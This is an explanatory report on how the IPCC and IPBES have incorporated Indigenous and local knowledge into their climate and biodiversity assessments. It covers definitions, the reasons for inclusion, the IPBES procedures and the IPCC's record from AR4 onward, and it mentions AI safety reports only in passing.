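# How international science assessments incorporated Indigenous and local knowledge, and lessons for AI

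## What is Indigenous and local knowledge, and why do scientific assessments want it?

Indigenous and local knowledge is what people know about a place because they live and work there and have learned from those who did so before them. International scientific assessments, the large reports in which experts review existing research for governments, made little use of it before the 2000s. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for nature, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), have since tried to include it. Their approaches differed, and people still dispute how well either body did. Their record also matters for newer assessments, such as the international reports on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), whose writers must also decide what to do with knowledge that hasn't been published in journals.

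### How the IPCC makes an assessment

An assessment is a structured expert review of existing knowledge. Governments commission it to inform their decisions, but its authors don't tell them which policy to choose or run experiments for it. The IPCC's description of author roles (2024) gives the essence of a lead author's task as "synthesis of material drawn from available literature". Much of the difficulty with including Indigenous and local knowledge comes from this reliance on literature, because a good deal of that knowledge exists only in speech, practice and ceremony.

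The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, which meet as "the Panel", usually twice a year, and take all the major decisions. Three Working Groups do the scientific work. The first covers the physical science of climate, the second covers impacts and adaptation, and the third covers mitigation, meaning cuts in emissions. Each cycle of about seven years produces a new Assessment Report. The sixth (AR6) came out between 2021 and 2023, and authors are now writing the seventh (AR7).

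An IPCC report takes three to four years to produce, according to *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for an IPCC workshop on knowledge systems held in Reading in February 2026. The process starts with a scoping meeting, where experts nominated by governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected scientific leadership (the Bureau) draft an outline. The meeting for AR7 had 240 attendees. The outline lists chapter titles with indicative bullet points under each, and the Panel has to agree it. A subject missing from the outline can be added later only if the report's authors choose to include it.

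Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the Bureau selects them. In August 2025 the IPCC announced that 664 authors and review editors had been chosen for AR7 from 3,771 nominees. Those selected come from 111 countries, and 51 per cent are from developing countries and economies in transition, up from 44 per cent in AR6. A coordinating lead author runs a chapter, lead authors write it and are responsible for it, and review editors check that the team has dealt properly with comments. Contributing authors supply material when a lead author asks them to. They need no nomination, so this is the easiest role for an outsider to get, but they have no formal say over the final text.

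AR6 cites about 60,000 references, some 32,000 of them in the Working Group II report. The overwhelming majority are in English, and the IPCC's rules give priority to peer-reviewed work. IPCC authors draw findings from these sources and assign each finding a level of confidence based on how good the evidence is and how far the sources agree.

The authors first circulate a rough draft among themselves. Outside experts comment on the next draft, and both experts and governments comment on the one after that. In AR6, Working Group III received about 22,000 comments in the first outside review and 32,000 in the second. The authors must answer every comment, either accepting it or explaining why they rejected it, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and responses. Anyone with relevant expertise can register as a reviewer, subject to screening.

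At the end of an assessment, governments "accept" the full report, which in the IPCC's procedures (2018) means that they regard it as comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed it line by line. They negotiate the shorter Summary for Policymakers line by line, with its authors present, and nearly always decide by consensus. Authors may then adjust the full report slightly to match the summary. *Politics of approval*, a study of these sessions, finds that governments also influence the text earlier, through the outline, the nomination of authors and the review of drafts.

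Governments also decide when the reports appear. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Panel failed, for the sixth meeting in a row, to agree on a timeline for the AR7 reports. In early December it settled a budget for 2027 but put off the timeline again, to a meeting in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). An Indigenous People whose territory lies inside a state, or across the border of two, has no seat on the Panel, where these decisions are made, though its members can take part as authors, reviewers or observers.

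IPBES closely resembles the IPCC. Governments set it up in 2012 to assess knowledge about biodiversity and what people gain from nature. They agree the scope of each report, experts write and revise it through rounds of outside review, and governments approve the summary. Peter Bates of IPBES put its membership at 152 countries in *Indigenous Knowledge and the IPCC* (2026), a set of talks by Bates, Sherilee Harper and Grace Balawag at the Reading workshop. A US presidential memorandum of January 2026 ordered withdrawal from both bodies, the Mail & Guardian reported. The main difference is that IPBES included work with Indigenous and local knowledge in its objectives from the beginning, whereas the IPCC was already two decades old when it began to pay attention to it. The IPCC's own leadership acknowledges this in *IPCC Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems* (Skea, Pichs-Madruga and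 colleagues, 2026), which calls the IPCC's approach "less systematic" than that of IPBES.

### What the two terms mean

The IPCC's AR6 glossary defines Indigenous knowledge as the "understandings, skills and philosophies" of societies with "long histories of interaction with their natural surroundings". It also links this knowledge to language, systems of classification, ritual and values. An Inuit hunter, for example, judges whether new ice will carry a sled by its colour, its sound and how it responds to a harpoon blow. Hunters learn this on the ice from older relatives, in a language with dozens of exact terms for kinds and states of ice. At the same time, they learn when to travel, who decides, and how to share what they catch. A researcher can write down the harpoon test, but the rest is harder to separate from its context.

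Indigenous organisations stress that such knowledge is also current. The Inuit Circumpolar Council, which represents Inuit across four countries, calls it "a systematic way of thinking" about biological, physical, cultural and spiritual systems, and includes what people learn today. *Indigenous Knowledge Systems* (Van Bavel et al., 2022) quotes that definition as one of many, and adds that in an Indigenous worldview knowledge "cannot be separated from governance".

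Local knowledge, in the same IPCC glossary, means "understandings and skills" that individuals and populations develop and that are "specific to the places where they live". It doesn't require a long history or a distinct culture. Inshore fishers in Newfoundland, most of them descended from European settlers, had this kind of knowledge. In the 1980s they noticed that the cod near the coast were getting smaller and scarcer, while government scientists, who relied heavily on data from offshore waters, kept overestimating the health of the stock. Canada closed the fishery in 1992. Under the glossary's definition everyone has some local knowledge, as the *Background material* points out. *Local knowledge and practitioner knowledge* (McElwee, 2026) quotes another IPCC wording, which describes it as a possible mix of personal experience, practice, tradition and scientific knowledge.

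A related term, practitioner knowledge, covers what people learn by doing a job, such as running an adaptation programme. The IPCC often uses the term but has never formally defined it. IPBES declines to define Indigenous and local knowledge. Its member governments agreed in the *Approach to recognizing and working with indigenous and local knowledge* (2017) that definitions depend too much on context, and instead described it generally as bodies of knowledge, practice and belief that people test and contest by their own means, and that keep changing.

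The Inuit hunter and the Newfoundland fisher differ most sharply in their legal and political standing. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. The only four states to vote against it, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, have since endorsed it. It recognises Indigenous Peoples as peoples, with collective rights and a right to self-determination. Article 31 gives them the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their traditional knowledge, and other articles provide for their participation in decisions that affect them and for their free, prior and informed consent. The Declaration is not a treaty and no court enforces it directly, but it makes Indigenous Peoples holders of rights over their knowledge, whereas a fisher or a farmer is normally one interested party among others. This is a main reason many Indigenous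 organisations object to a single term for Indigenous and local knowledge.

### Three reasons to include it

People who want assessments to draw on this knowledge give three kinds of reason, often together. The first is that it improves the evidence. Climate stations and field biologists are scarce in the Arctic, in high mountains and in much of the tropics, and people who live there see changes that no instrument records. Skea and colleagues expect local knowledge to give more complete data on climate impacts, above all in remote areas. The International Work Group for Indigenous Affairs (IWGIA 2022) points to memory of past events, which helps people judge a risk that may recur only once in several generations. The IPBES approach adds that dialogue with other knowledge systems can bring new perspectives, which may improve the questions an assessment addresses as well as its data.

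The cod fishery shows how much can depend on local knowledge. It also shows a limit, because fishers in one bay know that bay but cannot see the whole stock. IPBES lists scale among its general challenges for the same reason, since most of this knowledge is local while its assessments are regional or global. And if better evidence is the only reason to include local knowledge, an author who finds that local observations add nothing to the satellite record may leave them out without wronging anyone.

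A second reason is legitimacy, which usually means that the people who have to live with an assessment's results can regard the process as fair. Even sound findings do little good if nobody trusts them. The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues endorsed IPBES's 2019 Global Assessment, an endorsement that more journal articles would not have secured. It is less clear how much such endorsements achieve afterwards. In Reading, Bates listed continuing problems that included a lack of national uptake of IPBES findings and few clear impacts on governments and business. The claim that wider participation leads to wider use is plausible, but the experience of IPBES, the body that has worked hardest at participation, does not yet support it.

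The third reason is rights. If a People has the right to control its knowledge and to take part in decisions that affect it, then an assessment owes it a role even if its participation changes no findings and persuades no additional readers. Harper's part of the Reading talks shows the IPCC's reports moving in this direction. On Harper's reading, the IPCC's 2019 special report on the ocean and the frozen regions presents Indigenous knowledge as critical to understanding, responding to and governing climate change. For the 2022 Working Group II report, Harper listed the same three items and added "via self-determination". Self-determination concerns who decides, which goes beyond the claims about evidence and usefulness in the first two items.

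It is debatable how far this third reason binds a body like the IPCC. Article 41 of the Declaration calls on UN bodies and other intergovernmental organisations to ensure that Indigenous Peoples participate on issues that affect them. An assessment passes no laws and allots no land, so one could argue that it affects them only indirectly. But governments use assessments to make climate policy, and some of that policy concerns Indigenous forests and hunting grounds. The disagreement came up at the workshop. Skea and colleagues report that Indigenous participants emphasised their right to take part in intergovernmental processes, and that people from inside the IPCC replied that it is an intergovernmental body with established procedures.

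Two earlier assessments had already combined these reasons, with different emphases. The Arctic Climate Impact Assessment of 2004–2005 was partly a project of the Arctic Council, a forum of eight states. Indigenous organisations already had political standing there as permanent participants when the assessment devoted a chapter to Indigenous perspectives on a changing Arctic. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a UN-backed review that ran from 2001 to 2005, engaged with local and Indigenous knowledge mostly in the smaller regional and community studies that accompanied its main global work. In one of these, at Vilcanota in Peru, Quechua communities reworked the assessment's framework using their own concepts.

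### Why the reasons call for different procedures

Suppose a coastal community has watched its sea ice for three generations, and an anthropologist has published some of what its hunters say. An assessment team that wants better evidence should find the anthropologist's paper, search for community reports and recordings that journal indexes don't list, and judge how reliable they are. The team can do all this during its literature review, without meeting the hunters.

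A team concerned with legitimacy would want people from Indigenous and local communities among the authors and reviewers, early enough to influence the assessment, and would want to show them how it had answered their comments. This concern can change whom the team chooses, because the best-informed expert on the ice may be an anthropologist whose presence would not reassure the community.

If the reason for including Indigenous and local knowledge is instead to respect rights, the community would choose who speaks for it through its own institutions. It would do this at the scoping stage, before others have fixed the questions, and it could also say no. IPBES has accepted a version of this. It seeks consent "as appropriate" before it draws on such knowledge, and holds that its activities should not go ahead where they would prejudice internationally recognised rights. A refusal leaves a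 gap in the evidence, but from the standpoint of rights the procedure has still worked as it should.

The aims can therefore conflict, most plainly over openness. The IPCC wants anyone to be able to find, access and reuse the data behind its figures. This is good scientific practice, but a community guarding the location of a breeding ground or the content of a ceremony has good reason to resist it. Citing the anthropologist's paper is easy and improves the evidence, but the hunters may never have agreed to that use of their knowledge. A seat on an author team can give an assessment legitimacy without changing its text.

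Not all three reasons apply to every group. The case for listening to the Newfoundland fishers rests almost entirely on evidence and legitimacy. A 2018 UN declaration on peasants and other rural workers recognises small-scale fishers' right to protect their traditional and local knowledge, but it does not make them a self-determining people, and an assessment could consult them well without addressing who governs them.

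## How does IPBES bring Indigenous and local knowledge into a report?

IPBES committed itself to Indigenous and local knowledge (ILK) before it started any assessments. The governments that set up the platform in Panama City in April 2012 adopted eleven operating principles, one of which is to "recognize and respect" what this knowledge contributes to the conservation and sustainable use of nature (Hill, Adem and colleagues, *Working with indigenous, local and scientific knowledge in assessments of nature*, 2020). Most of these governments had already promised something similar under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. Its Article 8(j) obliges parties to respect and preserve the knowledge of indigenous and local communities. The climate convention of the same year has no such article, which may partly explain why the IPCC came to the subject later.

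The principle left open what authors should do. At the first IPBES Plenary, in January 2013, governments asked the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, the scientific committee that oversees the platform's reports, to recommend procedures. The Panel held a workshop in Tokyo that June with UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) and the UN University. IPBES's *Initial elements for an approach towards principles and procedures* (2013) records that participants wanted knowledge holders to take part in the Panel itself. They also wanted a working group of knowledge holders and scientists to draw up rules on consent and culturally suitable ways to review findings. A guide was planned for approval by early 2016, but governments adopted one in March 2017. By then, IPBES had published one assessment that used ILK and had several more under way.

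Those early assessments did have a conceptual framework, which governments had agreed in December 2013. Sandra Díaz and colleagues set it out in *The IPBES Conceptual Framework* (2015). It is a diagram of six linked elements: nature, what nature provides to people, a good quality of life, human-made assets, the direct causes of change in nature (such as land clearing), and the institutions and other indirect causes behind them. Some elements have more than one name. What an ecologist calls biodiversity and ecosystems can also appear as Mother Earth, ecosystem services as nature's gifts, and human well-being as living in balance and harmony with Mother Earth. Readers can use either set of terms to follow the links between the elements.

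Putting two names in one box of the diagram solved a diplomatic problem better than a philosophical one, because the names don't mean the same thing. For many Andean communities, Mother Earth is a being to whom people have obligations, and counting species doesn't measure those obligations. Even so, IIED (2026), a London research institute on environment and development, regards the framework and the multiple evidence base together as the "most decisive enabling condition" for this work in IPBES. The multiple evidence base is an approach that sets knowledge systems side by side, each validated by its own standards. The framework helps in practice because an author who wants to write about reciprocity with nature can answer a sceptical colleague by pointing to a diagram that governments have approved.

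### The four phases of the 2017 Approach

The 2017 guide, known as the ILK Approach, divides the work on an assessment into four phases. The work starts during scoping, before governments have settled the outline. Experts and communities are supposed to define the problem together and produce key questions. IPBES offers three general questions to adapt: what Indigenous Peoples and local communities contribute to the care of nature, what undermines that contribution and their own quality of life, and which policies would strengthen their part in governing nature.

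All three questions are about the role of communities in a subject someone else has chosen. Hill and colleagues note that communities may have their own questions, so they consider it vital to involve Indigenous networks at scoping. They would also give those networks the time and resources to request assessment topics.

Once governments have approved the assessment, its authors gather and synthesise evidence. They can use journal articles, reports and maps, as well as song, dance, ritual, oral accounts and artwork, but the material must be "recorded, referenceable and accessible". Where nobody has recorded what a community knows, IPBES can only encourage partner organisations to fill the gap by holding local workshops. The authors use the ordinary IPBES confidence levels in their synthesis. Governments also asked them to balance large-scale data with cases that show "practices, world views,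 voices and faces", and to describe where different ways of knowing lead to different understandings.

Next, communities review the drafts. When the assessment is finished, IPBES takes the findings back to them. This is meant to give people who contributed time and knowledge something they can use in return. Bates, who works in the IPBES support unit for ILK, listed webinars, fact sheets and other materials for Indigenous readers, and hopes communities will use them in negotiations, funding applications and teaching. After the 2024 transformative change assessment, for example, IPBES (2025) published a guide to the ILK in the summary and how the authors had worked with it.

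Critics find the final phase the weakest. *When biodiversity science speaks to business, who speaks for the forest*, a commentary in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, grants that IPBES has largely succeeded in recognising ILK in its reports. But it objects that when IPBES then convenes businesses, financial institutions and civil society to discuss how to apply its findings, communities join as stakeholders without having helped to design the process.

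### The people and the workshops

The Approach distinguishes three kinds of participant. ILK holders have knowledge from their own community. ILK experts also come from Indigenous Peoples or local communities, and know about such knowledge and the issues around it, often across a region. Experts on ILK have studied the subject but need not belong to any such community (a non-Indigenous anthropologist, for example). According to a footnote in the Approach, the formal procedures use "indigenous and local knowledge experts" to cover both of the last two groups. An author team can therefore meet a requirement for ILK expertise without including anyone Indigenous.

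IPBES uses "local communities" in a narrower sense than usual. According to Skea and colleagues, Bates told the Reading workshop that IPBES guidance uses the term for communities whose traditional ways of life support biodiversity, such as some Afro-descendant and peasant communities. It generally does not cover people of European descent in the United States, who mostly share the schooling and outlook of the society around them. Hill and colleagues likewise exclude urban beekeepers, whom they class as a community of interest. By this definition, the Newfoundland cod fishers would be a doubtful case. Bates also gave a practical reason for joining "Indigenous" and "local" in one term. Some governments do not recognise the Indigenous groups within their borders, and IPBES would struggle to invite those groups to events for Indigenous knowledge alone.

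A task force of 14 people, 10 of them Indigenous, oversees the work across all IPBES assessments. It developed the Approach and the later guidance on methods, and it reviews progress each year. The technical support unit, hosted by UNESCO, coordinates the work day to day. Bates called the task force an engine for work on the ground and said it needs extra time and funding.

In each assessment, the ILK liaison group has the main responsibility. Its members are authors from different chapters with relevant expertise. They write the ILK questions for each chapter, synthesise the material, check that the chapters reflect it and meet regularly with the task force. According to the briefing by Skea and colleagues, one of the assessment's co-chairs also acts, by informal custom, as a "champion" for the subject. This matters because a co-chair can press other chapter authors to take the subject seriously,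 and the liaison group can propose text but has no authority over them.

Dialogue workshops bring these authors together with Indigenous and local participants. Bates said that a full assessment has four. The first takes place online during scoping. At the second, held once the authors have started, participants discuss the framing and main themes. They go through the first drafts at the third, and the second drafts and the draft summary for policymakers at the fourth. Fast-track assessments have only two workshops. Some workshops include community visits or ceremony. Hill and colleagues think the setting affects what people can learn, and recommend that a community host the dialogue in its own territory, where visitors can see the knowledge in use. They also advise preparing the event with the hosts from the start. They write that researchers have often taken such knowledge out of its context,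 and that communities have reason to fear theft.

Two arrangements give the workshops some influence over the assessment. Participants' remarks on a draft go into the review as formal comments, so the authors have to answer them. The workshops also produce published reports that chapters can cite, which satisfies the rule that evidence must be referenceable. IPBES names the participants as authors in the citation, so the report of a meeting in Bonn from 29 June to 1 July 2022 is cited as Batzin, Conde and colleagues (2022), in *First indigenous and local knowledge dialogue workshop*. Unlike the hunters in an anthropologist's paper, the people named in a workshop report knew what the meeting was for, and IPBES has rules on their consent.

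The reports differ a good deal from the knowledge itself, though. IPBES's *Report of the second Indigenous and local knowledge dialogue workshop* (2023), on a draft of the transformative change assessment, organizes the discussion by the draft's chapters, with headings such as "Governance" and "Rights and justice". Chapter authors can easily find the relevant passages, but they receive the participants' views already sorted into the assessment's categories.

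For people who can't attend, each assessment issues an open call for contributions. Anyone can send community reports, videos, art or poetry, which go into a library for the authors. The liaison group can also recruit contributing authors. The Approach also provided for a web platform with a public roster of experts, a repository and rounds of online consultation. Governments made it the centre of the "participatory mechanism", but three years later Hill and colleagues reported that the platform was still not running.

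None of these channels extends to the final negotiation. Indigenous organisations can attend the Plenary as observers, but only governments decide on the text. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026) records that governments at the February 2026 session in Manchester disagreed over references to human rights and to free, prior and informed consent in the summary of an assessment on business and biodiversity. After the summary was approved, the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services welcomed its recognition of knowledge holders but denounced its failure to recognise rights of self-determination.

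### Pollination, the pilot

IPBES tried out much of this on a small subject before it wrote the rules. Its first thematic assessment, completed in February 2016, covered pollinators, pollination and food production. Bees were a good choice for a trial because people in many parts of the world keep them or gather wild honey, and know which plants they visit and when. Much of that knowledge was directly relevant to the scientists' questions.

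The assessment drew on a search of the literature on ILK and on a global dialogue workshop with knowledge holders, held in Panama in December 2014. UNESCO published the workshop's proceedings, which the assessment could then cite. One chapter covered biocultural diversity (the ways biological and cultural variety depend on each other) and the social and cultural values of pollinators. Rosemary Hill, later the lead author of the 2020 review, helped coordinate that chapter.

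Scale was the hardest problem. The pollination assessment collected many local cases and sorted them by theme to find patterns across places without averaging the cases into a single number. Hill and colleagues list this among the promising responses to the problem. Published cases can show that certain practices protect pollinators in a range of settings, but not how common those practices are, because the cases are not a representative sample.

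The pilot also produced the best-documented example of findings going back to a community. At a later dialogue in Hin Lad Nai, an Indigenous village in the hills of northern Thailand, participants discussed the assessment's key messages while walking through the community's land. The villagers and the organisations representing them had their own aims for the event, and these shaped its programme. Hill and colleagues judged the format "highly empowering".

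Hin Lad Nai is one village, and the verdict comes from people close to the work, since several of the review's 32 authors had held roles in IPBES. The review identifies sixteen practices in the Approach, such as building trust and allowing time for customary decisions, and supports each with a case. Nearly all the cases come from outside IPBES, such as seabird harvests in New Zealand, water research in northern Australia, and a clinic for traditional healers in Nepal. These cases are good reasons to think the practices work, but only Hin Lad Nai shows IPBES carrying one out.

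### The Global Assessment from start to end

The Global Assessment, which governments approved in Paris in May 2019, was a much larger test. About 150 experts in 50 countries prepared it, according to SwedBio, a programme at Stockholm University that developed methods for the work. It was the first global assessment of biodiversity since the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005. SwedBio also calls it the first to treat ILK and science as equally valid.

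Governments agreed on the scope of the assessment in February 2016, and its authors had been at work for months when the Approach was adopted in March 2017. By then, the phase in which communities help to define the problem had passed. Instead, the liaison group took the three general questions from the Approach and wrote narrower ones for the individual chapters. Authors who were reviewing trends in nature, for instance, also had to look for trends that communities had observed. One of the assessment's three co-chairs, Eduardo Brondízio, was an anthropologist with long experience in the Amazon.

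To answer the questions, the authors searched the published literature and put out an online call for material that such a search would miss. The call brought in 1,199 additional documents, which suggests that a search of journals alone would have left out a lot. The count doesn't show how much of this material influenced a finding. The whole assessment drew on roughly 15,000 sources.

The authors also consulted Indigenous and local representatives in person, partly alongside international meetings the representatives were already attending. Consulting people there saves money and reaches those who already know how UN processes work, but it is less likely to reach a herder or fisher who has never left the district.

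Pamela McElwee and others who wrote the assessment later reviewed their experience in the *Journal of Applied Ecology*. In a summary for the journal's blog, The Applied Ecologist, titled *How ecological assessments can benefit from engagement with Indigenous and local knowledge* (2020), they judged the effort worthwhile. They argued that working with ILK can help an assessment identify trends through a wider range of indicators and see how natural and cultural systems produce each other. They also concluded that success needs "a deliberate framework and approach from the start", along with extra money and time. Their own assessment met that standard only in part, because it began with the conceptual framework but the procedures arrived after the outline was settled.

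Hill and colleagues were more critical of who had taken part. Knowledge holders and experts from communities were still "poorly represented" in task forces, expert groups and author teams, despite special calls for nominations. They suggested that IPBES might need to try selection criteria other than scientific metrics. Under those metrics, an elder with fifty years' knowledge of a river will lose to a hydrologist because the elder has no publication record. They also thought the "relatively inflexible text-based format" was poorly suited to knowledge that people pass on in song or ritual, and that drawings, seasonal calendars and video might help.

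Their most far-reaching proposal was to share governance. They pointed to the Local Communities and Indigenous Peoples Platform under the climate convention, whose governing body has equal numbers of members from governments and communities, and suggested that IPBES might open its Bureau in a similar way. The Tokyo participants had made a similar request in 2013, when they asked for a place for knowledge holders on the Expert Panel. Governments accepted much of the Tokyo advice on methods but kept the decisions for themselves.

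### The nexus and transformative change assessments

In December 2024 governments approved two more assessments that had used the full set of procedures from the start. The nexus assessment covered the links between biodiversity, water, food and health, and the transformative change assessment covered deep changes in how societies treat nature. They shared the 2022 dialogue workshop in Bonn, held to discuss their framing before the authors had drafted much.

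The effect is visible in the first chapter of the nexus assessment. Governments had defined the subject by a list of sectors. Bates said that participants, through the workshops and contributing authors, described connections that the list left out, including self-determination, spirituality, reciprocity and knowledge handed down between generations. The chapter presents these in a figure that participants and authors developed together. The participants' contribution went beyond adding an example and changed how the chapter described its subject, although the subject itself remained the one governments had agreed.

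The second chapter used ILK more like ordinary evidence. It analysed 87 case studies that reported what Indigenous Peoples and local communities had observed about biodiversity, water, food, health and climate, and which indicators they had used. It also analysed studies by and with communities on the causes of change. The results include qualitative descriptions, so readers can see what people meant by an indicator as well as the direction of its trend.

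The transformative change assessment includes a Māori artwork, *Te Ira Tangata* by Makuini Te Whata-Chadwick, about the creation of the world and the passage of human ancestry from the spiritual to the physical. Skea and colleagues mention songs, videos and art of this kind in saying that IPBES has widened what counts as evidence. The artwork is good evidence of how Māori understand the kinship of people and nature, and a paraphrase would lose most of what it conveys. It can't show whether a forest is recovering, and nobody has offered it for that purpose.

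The nexus assessment had 165 experts, and four of its lead authors were Indigenous. Even with every procedure in place, few of the people responsible for the text were Indigenous.

### Why so few Indigenous authors?

Bates explained the reasons in Reading. Few members of Indigenous Peoples or local communities apply to become authors, and many have barely heard of IPBES. Those who look into it find a process built around scientific frameworks and quantitative methods. The main working language is English, and much of their knowledge has never been written down in English.

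Community experts also face a financial barrier, because IPBES does not pay its authors. A professor can usually count the work as part of a job the university already pays for, but a community expert may have no supporting institution and would give up income for three years. The nomination rules are another obstacle. Governments put forward most candidates, and those nominated by other organisations, including Indigenous ones, may fill no more than a fifth of the places. A government that does not recognise a people as Indigenous has little reason to nominate its members.

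Better workshops cannot fully make up for the shortage of authors. Bates acknowledged that authors who are not Indigenous often end up interpreting ILK "through a scientific lens". Workshop participants may spend three days explaining an idea, but someone else then decides how much of it goes into the chapter. Participants can object at the next review, and the authors have to reply, but they can reject the objection.

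More money would help with some of this, since it could pay for translation, travel and people's time, but it is not obvious where it will come from. Under the Approach, the number and format of workshops always depended on what IPBES could afford, and IPBES relied on partners for in-kind help. During discussion of the United States' announced withdrawal at the Manchester session, the Democratic Republic of the Congo asked members to reflect on the financial consequences and urged others to contribute.

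### A chapter of its own in 2028

IPBES's main response so far is in the plan for its second global assessment. Governments approved the plan in December 2024 and expect the assessment in 2028. Three co-chairs, from Kenya, the United States and China, lead a team of more than 120 experts, according to the University of Nairobi's *IPBES Announces Co-Chairs for Second Global Assessment of Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services*. Chapter 2 will cover different knowledge systems and the role of Indigenous Peoples and local communities. Its indicative length is 20,000 words, about 14 per cent of the 145,000 planned for the five chapters.

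The chapter is to assess the values, practices and institutions through which communities look after land and water, and how these respond to social and environmental change. Bates wants it to have more Indigenous authors and leadership than earlier work, and to use methods from Indigenous traditions. It might also present knowledge through audio recordings, pictures, rituals and languages other than English. To prepare for other parts of the assessment, IPBES held a four-day dialogue on future scenarios at Subic Bay in the Philippines in May 2025. The dialogue covered "Mother Earth-centric scenarios and models", among other topics (IPBES 2025).

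A separate chapter guarantees space for ILK and lets its authors organise the material by its own logic, without fitting it into a discussion of fisheries or finance. The risk is that the other chapter teams may decide ILK is no longer their responsibility. Governments tried to guard against this. IPBES's *Scoping report for a second global assessment of biodiversity and ecosystem services* (2025) requires the Chapter 2 team to advise the other teams on how to weave different world views together. The long Chapter 3, on status and trends, must include evidence from and about communities in each of its subchapters where relevant, and Chapter 5 must consider their customary institutions. The coordinating lead authors are to keep in close contact with the liaison group, and every expert on the assessment is supposed to know the Approach and the workshop reports.

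Whether that works depends partly on timing. All five chapters follow the same schedule, with first drafts due for outside review in mid-2026, so the Chapter 2 team has had to guide the other teams while all of them were writing. The author meeting planned for the third quarter of 2026 was the first at which the teams could compare full drafts in light of reviewers' comments.

The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *International biodiversity day* (2026) reports on a study, published that May, which calls IPBES arguably the frontrunner in working across knowledge systems. The study describes a productive shift under way but argues for more ambitious change. This assessment has limited time left to make such a change, because its second external review is due to open in the second quarter of 2027. Once the review opens, the authors may add new scientific literature only in response to a reviewer's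 comment. A participant in the last dialogue workshop who knows of a missing study will therefore be able to get it included only through a formal comment.

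## How has the IPCC treated Indigenous knowledge, from AR4 to AR7?

The IPCC has never adopted anything like the IPBES Approach. Its authors follow a general procedure on the use of literature, and each team decides how to treat Indigenous knowledge. Coverage has grown in every cycle since the Fourth Assessment Report (AR4) of 2007, but unevenly, and much of the growth has depended on authors interested in the subject. In February 2026 the IPCC held a workshop to start making its practice more systematic.

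### The rule on literature

Under the procedure, authors should give priority to "peer-reviewed scientific, technical and socio-economic literature if available". Skea and colleagues note in the report of that workshop that authors may also use other sources that provide crucial information, including conference proceedings and reports from governments, industry, research institutions and international organisations. Such material is known as grey literature. Authors must check the quality and validity of a grey source before they use it, and reviewers must be able to get a copy. Any source not in English needs an English abstract or executive summary.

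IPCC authors can therefore cite a community's own report on its sea ice, but not a conversation with one of its hunters. The procedures don't allow them to cite personal communications of scientific results, blogs, social media or broadcasts. If an Inuit hunter explains the harpoon test to a lead author, the author can't cite the explanation until someone writes it down and publishes it. Someone other than the hunter usually chooses the words, and often the language.

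The rule excludes more in practice than its wording does. Authors mostly find their sources through journal indexes, which don't list community reports or recordings, and the Working Group II authors in AR6 already had some 32,000 references to manage. In their briefing for the workshop, Skea and colleagues name two further barriers, language and the lack of a standard method for judging sources that haven't been peer reviewed. An author who wants to use such a source must therefore search harder for it and then defend it to reviewers without agreed criteria.

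An error in AR4 probably also made authors warier of everything published outside journals, though it had nothing to do with Indigenous knowledge. The Working Group II report stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a badly wrong date that came from a report by the conservation group WWF. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010, amid heavy press coverage, and governments revised its procedures over the next two years.

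### AR4 and AR5: who wrote the reports, and what they covered

The IPCC first acknowledged Indigenous knowledge in its Fourth Assessment Report (AR4), according to the briefing. Governments affirmed its importance at two sessions in 2009 and 2010. The environmental news site The Revelator reports that the IPCC worked with a UNESCO programme on local and Indigenous knowledge for the Fifth Assessment Report (AR5). In July 2011, the IPCC also co-sponsored a meeting in Mexico City on Indigenous Peoples and climate change. None of this changed the outline of AR5, which had no chapter on Indigenous Peoples.

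While authors were still writing AR5, researchers tried to predict how well its Working Group II report would cover the subject. They reasoned that people write about what they know, so they looked up the publications of all 309 coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors. Their search for articles published from 2000 to 2010 in English, French and Spanish returned 2,168, of which only 11 dealt with Indigenous populations and climate change. Nine of the 309 people, or 2.9 per cent, had written or co-written those 11 articles.

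The nine worked on six of the report's 30 chapters. None worked on the chapters for Asia, Australasia, or Central and South America, all regions with large Indigenous populations. The method measures expertise by journal articles, so it would give no credit to an elder who had never published. But nearly all IPCC authors are researchers, and a broader search for publications on Indigenous populations, without the link to climate, found only four more people.

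Outside review could have made up for this, so the researchers also examined the comments on the drafts of AR4's Working Group II report. Only 115 of the 37,185 comments, about 0.3 per cent, concerned Indigenous populations, though the authors accepted 98 of them. The draft chapter on Asia received two such comments, and the one on Europe received none.

After AR5 came out, one of these researchers and a different group of colleagues searched all 30 chapters and the Summary for Policymakers for words that signal Indigenous content, then read and classified the passages around them. They found 382 uses in the chapters, about 60 per cent more than in AR4. But AR5 had 30 chapters where AR4 had 20, so the average per chapter rose only from about 12 to 13. The share of chapters containing these words fell slightly, from 17 of 20 in AR4 to 24 of 30 in AR5.

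About 70 per cent of the passages made only general statements about Indigenous Peoples, often listing them among vulnerable groups. In 68 per cent of the relevant paragraphs, only one sentence was about them. Twenty-eight paragraphs presented them as victims of climate change, and 19 presented their knowledge as useful for adapting to it or monitoring it. The two themes seldom appeared together. Only two paragraphs in the report mentioned colonialism, oppression or racism in Indigenous Peoples' history, although research on their vulnerability commonly treats the loss of land as one of the main causes.

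When AR5 did use Indigenous knowledge, it mostly used it as a source of observations. A hunter's report could support a finding that ice was thinner, but the chapters included little about how hunters interpret such changes or decide what to do about them. The section on polar bears relied on scientific studies alone, even though Inuit hunters and biologists have disagreed for years about how the bears are faring. AR5 could have set out both accounts and explained why they differ.

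The prediction based on the authors' publications was partly right. The words appeared most often in the chapter on the polar regions (59 times), which had two of the nine experts. The chapter on human security, which had another two, came next with 58, and the chapter on Asia had fewer than ten. But the chapter on Australasia had 38, more than any other region outside the poles, although it had none of the nine experts. The influence may also run both ways, because the IPCC is more likely to choose people with Indigenous expertise for chapters where the subject is bound to come up.

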